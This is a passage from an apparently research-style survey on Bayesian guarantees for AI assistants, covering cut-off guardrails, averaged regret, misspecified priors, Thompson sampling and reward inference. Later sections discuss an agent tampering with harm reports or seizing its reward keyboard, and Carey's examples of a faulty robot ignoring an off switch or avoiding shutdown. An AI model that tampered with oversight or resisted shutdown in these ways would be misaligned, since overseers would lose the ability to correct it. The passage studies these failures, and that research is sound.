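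One guardrail, included for comparison, had access to the hidden list. When it accepted a 10% risk per pull, it still allowed many explosions, because 25 pulls at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one. A guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over the posterior prevented all explosions when its threshold was low, but allowed many when the threshold was higher.

The results for the guardrail with a cut-off depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail used little more than the leading hypothesis and rarely rejected anything, so explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent had few explosions but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, and sometimes worse, with both more explosions and less reward.

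A 99% guarantee in this experiment needs α below 1 in 102,400, which is towards the cautious end. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger when an arm really had a 50% chance of exploding. The guardrail overestimated harm much more often than the theorem requires, but with a large α those overestimates came mostly from the less dangerous arms, so they don't justify raising α. The experiment supports the theorem, but it doesn't show that a cut-off beats averaging at settings where the agent can still get much done.

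### What the prior still has to supply

The bound holds if the prior gives the truth enough weight, even if the prior is inaccurate. When the system compared average regrets, its decision depended on whether C had a probability of 1 or 4.5 in 100,000. With a cut-off, a designer who can't tell which is right can use the lower figure, and the system asks in both cases. The 99% also applies separately to every user whose values match C, whether such users are one in 100,000 or one in ten.

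If the stated prior is too low, the guarantee weakens gradually. With α at one in ten million, a true hypothesis with a prior of one in a million has a guarantee of 90% instead of 99%. If its prior is one in ten million or less, or if the prior left it out, there is no guarantee. Regret bounds can also depend on the prior weight of the truth. The system also needs the right probabilities for the data under each hypothesis, including the probabilities of people's choices.

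### How often the system would ask

Even if hypothesis A has 95% of the weight, a cut-off of one in ten million leaves room on the list for about half a million others, and any one of them can block an action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) applies a similar rule to a system that imitates a demonstrator and asks for help when it is uncertain. In one example with 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator and a cut-off of 10^−14, many models were still on the list after 1,000 steps.

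Everyday behaviour may never remove C from the list, because the behaviour may be equally likely under A and C. Asking the person directly works much better. Suppose the person would approve the plan under A, and under C would approve it by mistake once in 1,000 times. A single approval reduces the weight of C to about 1 in 100 million, below the cut-off, so C no longer makes the system ask about plans of that kind. If people approve by mistake 5% of the time, removing C takes two approvals. The burden on the person therefore depends more on how many kinds of plan trigger a warning than on how often the system acts.

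The system also needs something safe to do when it refuses. Under hypothesis D, asking the question reveals someone's hiding place. If D has a probability of one in a billion, the cut-off removes it, whereas worst-case regret counts it however improbable it is. But if D had a probability of one in a million, the list would contain warnings against both acting and asking, so the system would have to leave the files alone without telling anyone, if it had that option.

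Plaut and colleagues use no prior. Their system asks the mentor when its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. They assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. Over T steps, the expected damage beyond what the mentor would have caused shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 316,000 with five.

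They also prove that the system's average reward per step approaches the mentor's when both start from the same place, even if some mistakes are irreversible. These results are stronger than Cohen and Hutter's, which have no rates. However, the stronger results require a measure of distance that can separate two almost identical plans when only one of them deletes an irreplaceable photograph.

### Who answers the questions

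Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. In the act-or-ask example, if C is true and people approve by mistake 5% of the time, the first question has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. Setting δ to 1% doesn't lower that chance, because δ only limits the chance that the system wrongly drops C from the list. People are probably more likely to approve carelessly when the system asks them about thousands of harmless plans.

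Cohen and Hutter prefer a mentor who chooses the actions over one who watches and intervenes. They argue that a person might fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster but would still be very unlikely to stumble into it, because such sequences are complicated. A person who only approves or rejects plans the system designs does not provide this protection.

Asking doesn't prevent the harm when the person doesn't know the answer. Someone who has forgotten that a folder holds the only copy of something would approve the plan as readily if C were true as if A were. A system that assumes people remember everything would then count the approval as evidence against C.

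An agent could also interfere with the reports of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare two hypotheses about their harm variable: that it tracks real harm, and that it tracks recorded harm. While the recording works, the data can't distinguish them, so with a low enough cut-off both stay on the list. If the hypothesis about real harm treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about an agent that could seize the keyboard on which people enter its rewards, but they call it informal and say it needs more rigour.

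Finally, someone has to decide what counts as harm. If mild annoyance counts, B alone is enough to make the system ask. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a later guardrail that compares the predicted odds of harm from an action with the odds if the system abstains. A plan that raised the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in 100,000 could fail this test, though harm would still be very unlikely. They leave the definition of harm to people, and concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail. But their safety theorem evaluates harm under the Bayesian posterior instead of the unknown truth, and they leave open whether that posterior captures the relevant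 dangers.

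## How much of an averaged bound survives when the truth had little prior weight

A cut-off protects a user with rare values as long as the prior gave those values enough weight. A system that only minimises average regret keeps no list of warnings. If its prior gave the user's real values little weight, the harm depends on how much regret a low average still allows under a single hypothesis, and on how quickly data correct the prior. Supporters of averaged guarantees mostly expect data to correct the prior in time, and critics doubt it.

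### Dividing by the prior weight

Regret is never negative, so no hypothesis can contribute more than the whole of the average:

p(θ) × R(θ, π) ≤ BR(π)

Dividing both sides by p(θ) gives a limit for a user whose values match θ:

R(θ, π) ≤ BR(π) / p(θ)

In the act-or-ask example, acting has a Bayesian regret of about 0.60. Dividing by B's prior weight of 0.04999 gives a limit of about 12 on the regret under B, where the actual regret is 10. Under C the limit is about 60,000 and the actual regret is 10,000. The limit is exact only when one hypothesis accounts for all of the average regret. C accounts for a sixth of it, so its limit is six times the actual regret.

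The same division works for a group of hypotheses. B and C together have weight 0.05, so users in that group have an average regret of at most 12. Grouping helps when there are many hypotheses. With the 10^400 possible goals in *AssistanceZero*, a typical house has so little weight that dividing by it gives a useless bound, but thousands of houses that differ by a block or two can together have enough weight for a useful one. Liu and Li likewise note that a uniform prior over a large, structured set gives the truth a tiny weight and that strong bounds are still possible. But a group's average regret can be low even when a member like C has high regret.

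*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) uses the inequality in the other direction. If regret grows in proportion to time on problems with positive prior probability, Bayesian regret does too. An averaged bound that grows only as √T therefore rules out a permanent loss per decision under any hypothesis with positive weight, but it doesn't determine how long a temporary loss can last.

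If the prior gives the truth zero weight, the averaged bound puts no limit on the loss when that truth holds. Such priors occur in practice. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), GPT-4o wrote the prior for a customer-service task as a list of likely faults with probabilities, and the real fault wasn't on the list.

### A different mix of users

A designer may worry less about one user than about a population whose values follow a different distribution, q. For a fixed policy, there are three standard ways to use the Bayesian regret under p to bound the average regret under q.

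The simplest uses the density ratio, q(θ)/p(θ). If no hypothesis is more than M times as common among real users as in the stated prior, then

average under q = Σ over θ of (q(θ)/p(θ)) × p(θ) × R(θ, π) ≤ M × BR(π)

Total variation distance, TV, measures how much weight has to move to turn p into q. Moving weight between two hypotheses changes the average by at most the difference between their regrets, so

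average under q ≤ BR(π) + TV × (largest regret − smallest regret)

The chi-squared distance, χ², is the sum of (q(θ) − p(θ))²/p(θ). Since q and p both add up to 1, the change in the average is the sum of (q(θ) − p(θ)) × (R(θ, π) − BR(π)). Dividing the first factor by √p(θ), multiplying the second by it and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average under q ≤ BR(π) + √χ² × (standard deviation of regret under p)

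The table applies all three to acting without asking. In the first row, 0.00009 of the weight moves from B to C, which raises C's weight tenfold to 0.0001. In the second, the same amount moves from B to A. In the last, every user has the values in C.

| Real users | True average | Density ratio | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ten times as common | 1.499 | 6.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
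| A slightly more common | 0.599 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.61 |
| Everyone is C | 10,000 | 59,990 | 10,001 | 10,024 |

Total variation gives the same limit in the first two rows because it does not depend on which hypotheses the weight moved to. The density ratio gives a weak limit when a rare hypothesis becomes more common, and its last entry is the same division by prior weight as before.

Only the density-ratio limit follows from the averaged guarantee alone. The others also require the largest regret or the spread of regrets, and a designer who knows the largest regret already has a worst-case bound. If the stated prior gave C no weight, the density ratio and χ² would be infinite, but total variation would still give a finite limit if losses were bounded.

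### When the prior also decides what the system tries

A learning system's prior affects which actions it tries, and so which data it sees. Liu and Li work out how much this matters for Thompson sampling in the simplest nontrivial case, with two actions and two hypotheses.

Suppose an assistant can write summaries in a familiar format, which the user likes half the time, or in a new one. In truth the user likes the new format with probability ½ + Δ. Under the rival hypothesis the probability is ½ − Δ. If the truth has a small prior weight p, Thompson sampling starts by trying the new format in only a fraction p of its decisions, and the familiar format gives no evidence either way. Over T decisions it therefore gets roughly pT useful observations. Detecting a difference of Δ takes about 1/Δ² of them, so if Δ is around 1/√(pT), the system is still unsure at the end. It has lost Δ on most decisions,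 for a total of about

T × 1/√(pT) = √(T/p)

Liu and Li prove that regret can be this large, up to a constant, and that it can't grow faster if no single observation changes the odds by more than a fixed factor. When the prior strongly favours the truth, the rate is √((1 − p)T).

Over a million decisions, ignoring constants, regret is about 10,000 if the prior gave the truth a weight of 1%, about 1,000 if the prior was even, and about 100 if it gave the truth 99%. Compared with an even prior, putting 99% on one hypothesis therefore cuts regret about tenfold if that hypothesis is true and raises it about tenfold if it is false.

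For the upper bound, Liu and Li follow the truth's weight until it either rises by half or falls to some low level b. Because the inverse posterior is a martingale, the chance of falling to b first is at most b/p. In that case they assume a loss of Δ on every decision, which adds at most (b/p) × ΔT to the expected regret. Before the weight reaches either level, the system tries the new format at least a fraction b of the time, so this stage lasts about 1/(bΔ²) decisions and adds about 1/(bΔ) to the regret. The two terms are equal when b = √(p/T)/Δ, and each is then √(T/p). Repeating the argument from the higher weight adds smaller and smaller terms.

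The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but can be far apart in size. With p at 1% and a million decisions, the proved lower bound is about 42 and the proved upper bound is more than 14 million, although regret can't exceed one million. Dividing Russo and Van Roy's averaged bound for this prior, 237, by 0.01 gives a more useful bound of about 23,700.

When p is below 1/T, √(T/p) is larger than T, so the rate gives no information. The summary example shows why, since the system would expect to try the right format less than once. For a hypothesis with C's weight of 1 in 100,000, the rate gives no information about any task shorter than 100,000 decisions.

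A different algorithm can reduce the damage. EXP4, which isn't Bayesian, treats each hypothesis as an expert and uses the prior as the experts' starting weights. Liu and Li give its regret, up to a constant, as

K × T × γ + (1/γ) × ln(1/p)

where K is the number of actions and γ is a setting the designer chooses. With γ = 1/√T, two actions and a million decisions, this is about 6,600 for p = 1% and 13,500 for p = 1 in 100,000, where √(T/p) is about 316,000. But it is still about 2,000 when p = 99%, so the designer gives up most of the benefit of a good prior. Liu and Li think Thompson sampling explores too little in general. Whether a version that explores more could keep the benefit was an open question when they wrote.

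### A slightly wrong prior in a short task

Simchowitz and colleagues allow any two priors and any number of actions. They compare Thompson sampling with the wrong prior to Thompson sampling with the right one, on users drawn from the right one. For a task of H decisions (the horizon), the difference in expected total reward is at most

2H² × TV × w

where w is the largest possible gap between the best and worst actions' average rewards.

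H appears twice for different reasons. At each decision, the distance between the two systems' posteriors limits the chance that they choose differently. Data can push the posteriors apart in particular cases, but Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the expected distance between them is at most twice the distance between the priors. Over H decisions, the chance that the systems ever behave differently is therefore at most 2H × TV. Once they do, the system with the wrong prior could lose up to w on every decision, or H × w in all.

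Their abstract says that performance degrades "gracefully". That is fair for short tasks of fixed length, since halving the error in the prior halves the bound, but it's less fair as tasks get longer. The bound guarantees a loss below 1% of w per decision only if TV is at most 0.0005 for ten decisions, or 0.00005 for a hundred. Once TV reaches 1/(2H), the bound equals the most the system could lose, so it guarantees nothing. For the population in which C is ten times as common as expected, that happens at about 5,600 decisions.

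The loss can actually grow with the square of the number of decisions, H, as the upper bound allows. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem with a huge number of actions, one of which gives a reward of nearly 1 while the rest give almost nothing. An extra action has a small probability ε of being the best of all. Otherwise it gives very little, but the exact amount reveals which action is the good one. Thompson sampling with the right prior tries the extra action with probability ε at each decision, because that is its chance of being the best, and after trying it knows which action to take for the rest of the task. A prior that sets ε to zero is wrong by a TV of only ε, but the system then never tries the extra action and so almost never finds the good one. The loss is about ½εH². With 100 decisions and ε = 0.0001, it is about 0.5, and the upper bound is 2.

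A system that planned ahead would try the revealing action immediately under either prior. In a simulation with 16 possible tasks, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a look-ahead algorithm started with the revealing actions even when its prior was wrong. Thompson sampling never chose them, because they were not the best action under any hypothesis.

A designer who has promised a certain average regret needs to know instead how far the real average can exceed it. The total variation limit for fixed policies applies here, since a learning algorithm is also a policy. Total regret can't exceed H × w, so the excess is at most H × TV × w. With two actions, a million decisions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a TV of 0.00009, Russo and Van Roy's bound rises by only 90, from 833 to 923, whereas the term with H squared, 2H² × TV, is 180 million. In the problem with the revealing action, the designer's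 own calculation would already have predicted almost total failure, so the wrong prior didn't push average regret above what was promised, although it deprived the system of a chance to do better.

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, prove a similar result using KL divergence. If the K actions are independent, the average regret per decision over T decisions is at most

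√(K × ln K / (2T)) + √(K/2 × KL)

where KL measures the distance from the true prior for one action to the stated one. The second term doesn't shrink with time. Its advantage is that a designer can replace KL with the system's excess error when predicting past users' responses, which is easier to estimate than a distance between priors. In the problem with the revealing action, KL is infinite because the stated prior rules out something that can happen, so there is no conflict with the squared horizon.

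When the same designer serves many users, the designer can use data from early users to improve the prior for later ones. For two common families of priors, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the number of users needed to learn the prior to within a given total variation distance (TV) grows as 1/TV², so halving the error takes four times as many users. In a simulation with six correlated actions and ten decisions per user, 5,000 exploratory users were enough for a system that learned the correlations to compete with one that had the true prior. A system that learned only the average values did much worse.

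### Whether the data arrive in time

Defenders of averaging reply to most of this that the data will eventually overcome the prior if it gives the truth any positive probability p. In Liu and Li's problem, the regret per decision is about 1/√(pT), which falls to zero for a fixed p as the number of decisions T grows.

How long that takes depends on p. Ignoring constants, getting the loss down to 0.01 per decision takes a million decisions if p is 1%, and a billion if p is 1 in 100,000. At 100 decisions a day, that is about 27 years and 27,000 years, respectively. Simchowitz and colleagues' news site is an extreme case because it has only a handful of chances before a reader leaves, but 27,000 years is too long for a personal assistant as well.

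Cai and colleagues explain why long-run theorems and pessimistic examples can both be correct. The theorems keep one problem fixed as the horizon grows, while the examples choose a new problem for each horizon, so the truth can have less and less prior weight as the horizon gets longer. In one of their examples, a safe action succeeds half the time, and a risky one is equally likely to succeed three quarters or one quarter of the time. The stated prior, however, gives the good version of the risky action a probability of only 1/T², where T is the horizon. With a few actions, Thompson sampling has only about a 1 in T chance of ever trying a risky one. Whenever a risky action is in fact good, the system therefore loses about a quarter of a success per decision for the whole task.

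In this example, with two actions and 1,000 decisions, Cai and colleagues' own bound has a penalty of about 1.8 per decision. The largest possible regret is 1, so the bound gives no usable figure for the penalty, although the example confirms that the penalty need not fade.

A designer could avoid such priors by spreading the weight widely. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), standard long-run theorems for Thompson sampling rely on a vague prior to make the system try every action often enough. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) warns that this analysis works only for simple problems with separate actions, while the analysis that assumes the true prior extends to much richer problems. A vague prior over human values would also leave out the knowledge that makes a prior useful.

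The waiting times above assume that the system learns only by trying the action it thinks is wrong, but evidence about values often arrives in other ways. Suppose the system watches a person who makes the choice that fits their true values with probability 0.88, while the rival hypothesis gives that choice a probability of 0.12. On average, about eight observed choices are enough to raise the true hypothesis from a probability of 1 in 100,000 to even odds, compared with a billion decisions when the system learns only from its own actions.

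 Which figure applies depends on whether people reveal the relevant values without the system having to act on them first.

Several results support the more hopeful figure. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that even a small amount of preference data from a mediocre expert, collected before the system starts acting, significantly reduces its regret. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove that an algorithm that never explores has bounded regret when it shares data with one that explores, even if its regret grows in proportion to time when it runs alone. They suggest that sharing also corrects a bad Thompson sampling prior faster. For an assistant, the equivalent would be learning about one user's rare values from other users who have them. None of this helps with C if people's everyday choices are equally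 likely under A and C.

### Misleading data and stubborn priors

Experiments with wrong priors have mixed results, largely because the priors are wrong in different ways. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports almost identical regret across a range of means and variances for a normal prior. Those priors were inaccurate, but a normal distribution gives every region some weight, and none of them had an extremely small variance.

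Confidence in the prior matters more in *ParetoBandit* (2026), which describes a system that routes requests among language models. The system weights its prior as heavily as about 1,164 observations. This saves a lot of exploration if the prior ranks the models correctly, but the system can follow a wrong ranking for hundreds of requests. A prior worth about ten observations would influence its choices only slightly.

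Old data can mislead a system just as a prior can. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that starts with observations from a related environment and assumes that each action's average there is within some tolerance of its present average. In one simulation, the best action is worth 0.6, the runner-up is worth 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.05. The algorithm has 500 old observations of each action and makes 100,000 new decisions.

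The old data helped when their average for the best action was 0.58. They still helped at 0.49, even though the error was larger than the tolerance of 0.05, because 0.49 plus the tolerance is 0.54, which is above the runner-up's 0.5. At 0.40 the sum is 0.45, and the algorithm chose the runner-up on almost every decision. The harm was much smaller when the old data came from another reward-seeking algorithm, because that algorithm had rarely tried an action that looked poor.

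Prevost and colleagues point out that a fixed amount of old data eventually stops mattering, even in the worst of these cases. But 100,000 decisions weren't enough to overcome 500 old observations. Their algorithm rules out an action while the evidence against it exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of decisions so far, so doubling the misleading data roughly squares the number of decisions needed to overcome it. They also show that no algorithm can safely benefit from old data without some known limit on how misleading it is.

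Systems built on language models may not follow Bayes' rule. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave language models a choice among three options with fixed, noiseless rewards, so trying each once was enough to find the best. Changing only the options' labels moved the models from near-optimal to near-worst behaviour. Prompts could steer them towards exploring more. But dividing the averaged bound by a prior weight cannot predict such a system's regret, because its designer never stated the prior and the system may not update it properly.

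### Testing a particular system

If the list of hypotheses is short, a designer can measure the regret directly instead of relying on these bounds. The designer simulates a user with each set of values and runs the system for as many decisions as a real user would make. The result shows how long the system takes to recognise a rare user and how much that user loses in the meantime.

Longer lists call for a search for the most informative simulated users. These users have values with little prior weight, lose a lot if the system ignores those values, and behave day to day much like more typical users. Their low prior weight hardly matters if the system recognises them within a few low-stakes decisions, but the long-run theorems are irrelevant to them if recognition takes longer than the task lasts.

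Data from real users can show whether the averaged figure holds for the population, but they provide little evidence about the rarest values. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 user in 100,000 has the values in C, a designer would have to check about 300,000 users and find none. Simulated users are much cheaper, but they help only if they reveal their values as real people do.

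## When no hypothesis is true or the model of human behaviour is wrong

Data push the system towards the true hypothesis, however slowly, even when that hypothesis has a low prior weight. If none of the hypotheses is true, the system moves towards whichever one fits the data best. That hypothesis can predict nearly everything a person does and still be wrong about the one thing that matters, though defenders of averaged guarantees hope it will be close enough to the truth to act on.

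### The closest hypothesis and the least harmful one

Suppose hypotheses A and C also predict everyday choices. The person throws away an old file with probability 0.8 under A and 0.6 under C. The real person throws away 75% of old files, but the plan to reorganise everything would still be a catastrophe for them. Neither hypothesis is true, because A is wrong about the plan and C is wrong about the old files.

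After a series of observed choices, Bayes' rule gives

ln(odds of A against C) = ln(prior odds) + sum over choices of ln(P(choice | A) / P(choice | C))

By the law of large numbers, each choice adds KL(truth, C) − KL(truth, A) on average to the log odds of A over C. Here the divergences are 0.0499 and 0.0074, so each choice adds about 0.0425. If the two hypotheses start with equal weight, A typically leads by 70 to 1 after 100 choices. After 500 choices it leads by more than a million to one, even if the prior gave C 99.9% of the weight.

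The system therefore becomes certain of A and carries out the plan. Dai and colleagues credit Berk (1966) with the general result that, with data from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data, not how bad the consequences of being wrong would be. Keeping a list of plausible hypotheses doesn't help. With a cut-off of one in ten million and even starting odds, C drops off the list after about 380 choices. The theorem that protects the true hypothesis doesn't cover C, because C isn't exactly true.

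Ratings can mislead a system in a similar way. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. In a version of that example about drafts rated from 0 to 8, a person always gives a short draft one point more than a long one on the same topic, and gives every draft six points more if the topic is easy.

| | Easy topic | Hard topic | Average in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
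| Short draft | 7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Long draft | 6 | 0 | 4.5 |

Long drafts have the higher average rating because three quarters of them were about easy topics, which get higher ratings, while three quarters of the short drafts were about hard topics. The system chooses between two reward functions that don't depend on the topic. The first gives short drafts 1 and long drafts 0, which is the right order. The second gives short drafts 2.5 and long drafts 4.5. The mean squared error is 18 for the first and 6.75 for the second, so a system that fits the ratings picks the second, writes long drafts, and loses a point on each. With 100 rated topics, its chance of picking the first is below 1 in 5,000.

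If the system instead fits the difference between two drafts on the same topic, the six points cancel and it almost certainly picks the right function. Lee and colleagues tested this method on language-model responses, using three existing reward models as raters. They found that fitting differences reduced regret by 9.7% to 24% when each prompt had 512 rated responses. But the method only removes errors that affect every option equally, so it wouldn't help with C, where the error concerns one particular plan.

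### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

In those examples the system's actions didn't affect what it observed. When they do, the best-fitting hypothesis can depend on what the system is currently doing. Dai and colleagues analyze this case for Thompson sampling with two models and two actions, and apply their results to a firm that sets a price while learning about demand.

Suppose real demand at price p is 15 − 2p, but the firm thinks that raising the price by one loses only one sale. It considers two models of demand, 12 − p and 8 − p, for which the best prices are 6 and 4 respectively. At a price of 6, real demand is 3 and the models predict 6 and 2, so the evidence favours the second model. At a price of 4, real demand is 7 and the models predict 8 and 4, so the evidence favours the first. Whichever of these prices the firm charges, the evidence favours the model for which the other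 price is best.

The firm's beliefs then fluctuate forever. In this symmetrical case, it charges each price half the time in the long run. Revenue is 18 at the high price and 28 at the low one, so however much data the firm collects, it earns an average of 5 less per period than it would by always charging the low price.

Suppose the firm makes the opposite mistake. Real demand is 15 − p, and the firm's models are 24 − 2p and 16 − 2p, for which the best prices are again 6 and 4. Each price now produces evidence for the model under which it is best. The firm eventually settles on one price permanently, and random variation in early sales can determine which. Revenue is 54 at the high price and 44 at the low one, so a firm that settles on the low price earns 10 less per period and sees no evidence that would make it switch.

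In the remaining case, one model fits better at both prices. The posterior then concentrates on that model, and the firm's regret depends on whether the model's optimal price happens to be the right one.

When Thompson sampling is correctly specified, its regret per decision falls to zero, but these examples show that a small list of wrong models can prevent this. Dai and colleagues point out that the pattern comes from how the models differ from reality, so it also appears under other rules that use the posterior and give every action some probability. With many models, they expect beliefs to concentrate on one model or a few, because the conditions for beliefs to keep fluctuating among all of them become harder to meet.

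### A robot that ignores the off switch

In the off-switch game, an uncertain robot never expects to lose by letting the person decide. It calculates this with its own beliefs, however, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which those beliefs rule out the truth. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

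In the first example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. With 10% probability, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action is worth, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. If θ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the person's expected payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases combined can add to it.

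An off switch doesn't change what the faulty robot does, because shutting down is worth 0 and the robot thinks that continuing is worth at least 2. It may learn about θ from the order to shut down, but it would disobey whatever θ turned out to be. The robot is uncertain about how much continuing is worth, as the argument for deference requires, but it is certain that the value is positive. Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same failure.

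Theorems that favour deference exclude such cases by assumption. For example, *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should, under conditions that include the person never requesting a shutdown that would make things worse and the agent knowing everything the person has observed. The earlier theorems that Carey discusses assume that the robot has the correct posterior.

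Carey then tries several repairs. One is to hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second, which yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will take a route on which nobody can switch it off if it can find one. Another repair is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then even a working robot shuts down and achieves nothing.

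A subtler compensation gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward. If avoiding the switch slightly increases it, perhaps because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, the faulty robot avoids the switch and the loss is again 50.

Under another proposal, the robot follows orders for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts them. If the model predicts badly, the robot defers permanently. Carey's counterexample is a robot that gives a good action and a bad action the same label and can't tell them apart. The person always chooses the good action, so the robot's predictions look perfect. After the trial, the robot always performs the bad action, which means that if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down again.

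Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little of the system as possible, ideally only on a small module that programmers can verify. The robot should have no incentive to disable this module even when its prior and reward function are wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate reward functions for safety, which take strict priority over the reward for the task. That removes the need to trade safety against task performance, but the safety rewards must still be right.

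### Adding the missing hypothesis

Defenders of assistance games can reply that the faulty robot was too sure of itself, and that a small amount of doubt about the sign would have been enough to make it shut down. Suppose it gives the correct sign a probability of only 1%, and assumes the person gives a wrong order one time in 200. Shutting down is best only if the sign is correct and θ is 1, which has a prior probability of 0.5%. An order to shut down multiplies the odds that both are true by 199, raising the probability to about 50%. The robot now expects about −11 from continuing, so it shuts down.

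The designer has to know where the robot needs to be uncertain. Carey argues that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems will use approximations, and a mistake in an approximation could remove the uncertainty.

Adding hypotheses can also make the evidence less informative. Suppose the robot also assigns a 50% chance to the person ordering the opposite of what they want. A shutdown order is then equally likely whether or not shutting down is best, so the robot learns nothing from it. If a designer widens the hypotheses to include every kind of human behaviour, the system can't learn from any of that behaviour.

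In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb argues that no designer can widen the hypothesis class enough to include the truth, so a prior that leaves it out is the normal case. An agent can't represent a hypothesis that is more complex to compute than the agent itself. The real world contains the agent, along with other agents that may be modelling it, so the agent can't represent the world exactly.

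Leaving the truth out of the prior doesn't always do serious harm. Gelb describes a learner that assumes a coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at first. If heads and tails in fact alternate, the learner comes to predict heads with probability one half, which is a reasonable approximation. But suppose the sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 flips the learner has seen 21 heads and predicts another with probability 2/3, just before 32 tails in a row. It needs 11 of those tails to return to even odds. In every later run it favours the wrong outcome for about the first third, so its predictions never improve.

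A commenter on Gelb's article doubts that complexity is the obstacle, because a learner can sometimes identify a function that it couldn't compute. Suppose an unknown function gives either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but a single query about a fully connected network shows which function it is. Another commenter replies that such examples are contrived, and that a class of hypotheses which designers can specify and a system can learn is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

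The reply seems right about the universe, but a system that serves one person needs only a good enough account of what that person wants and how their choices depend on it. Describing that dependence is itself difficult, since people are at least as complicated as the systems that model them.

### Small errors in the model of the person

Hong and colleagues ask how accurate a model of human behaviour must be for a system to infer rewards correctly. They study systems that pick the reward parameter θ under which the observed behaviour is most likely.

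The negative result applies whenever the person has a continuous range of actions. For any data and any assumed model, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. In one example, adapted here to a dimmer switch, θ measures how bright someone likes a room. The person likes dim light but is oddly attracted to an extremely narrow band of settings near full brightness. They rarely choose a setting in that band, so the model predicts their behaviour almost perfectly. But if the system observes only one setting and it falls in that band, the system concludes that they like bright light.

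Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the person's quirks have to be exactly where the system happens to look. They also find a condition that rules it out. As θ increases, an action may become more likely and then less likely, but never the reverse. (Formally, the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in θ, both for the person and for the model.) If c measures the strength of the curvature, then

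expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence of the model from the person

With c = 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.01, the bound is 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2 in θ. The condition can fail even in simple problems. In a small grid, for example, going up may be the best move when θ is low or high but not in between.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in simulated grids with lava and a distant goal, and in a game where the player lands a spacecraft. The simulated people underestimated risk, cared too little about the future, misjudged the spacecraft's engines or were still learning to play. In each case, a more accurate model of the person led to a more accurate inferred reward. The researchers then pooled the play of ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved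 from near-perfect play towards how these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell.

These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves few ways for an error about behaviour to look like an unusual preference. Error in θ is also different from regret, and Hong and colleagues note that in some environments a small disagreement about rewards can lead to a large loss.

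Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, partly because they consider all possible reward functions. They analyse, among other errors, a slightly wrong discount rate, the rate at which later rewards count for less. Suppose entering a room earns 990 points and leaving it one step later loses 1,000. To someone who discounts by 1% per step, the room is worth nothing, so they are indifferent to entering it. To someone who discounts by 2%, it is worth 10 points. A system that assumes 2% will therefore infer the wrong rewards from the first person's indifference. If both rewards are multiplied by 1,000, that person is still indifferent, but the discrepancy grows to 10,000 points.

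Other errors do little harm. If the person's choices are less noisy than the system assumes, the system may infer rewards twice as large as the real ones. Doubling the rewards keeps the person's preferences in the same order, but it distorts any comparison with costs that the system learned in another way.

Hong and colleagues give a bound for wrong discount rates that grows in proportion to the error. But with four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 1% and 2%, the bound on the KL divergence is 400, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. Their result is therefore compatible with Skalse and Abate's.

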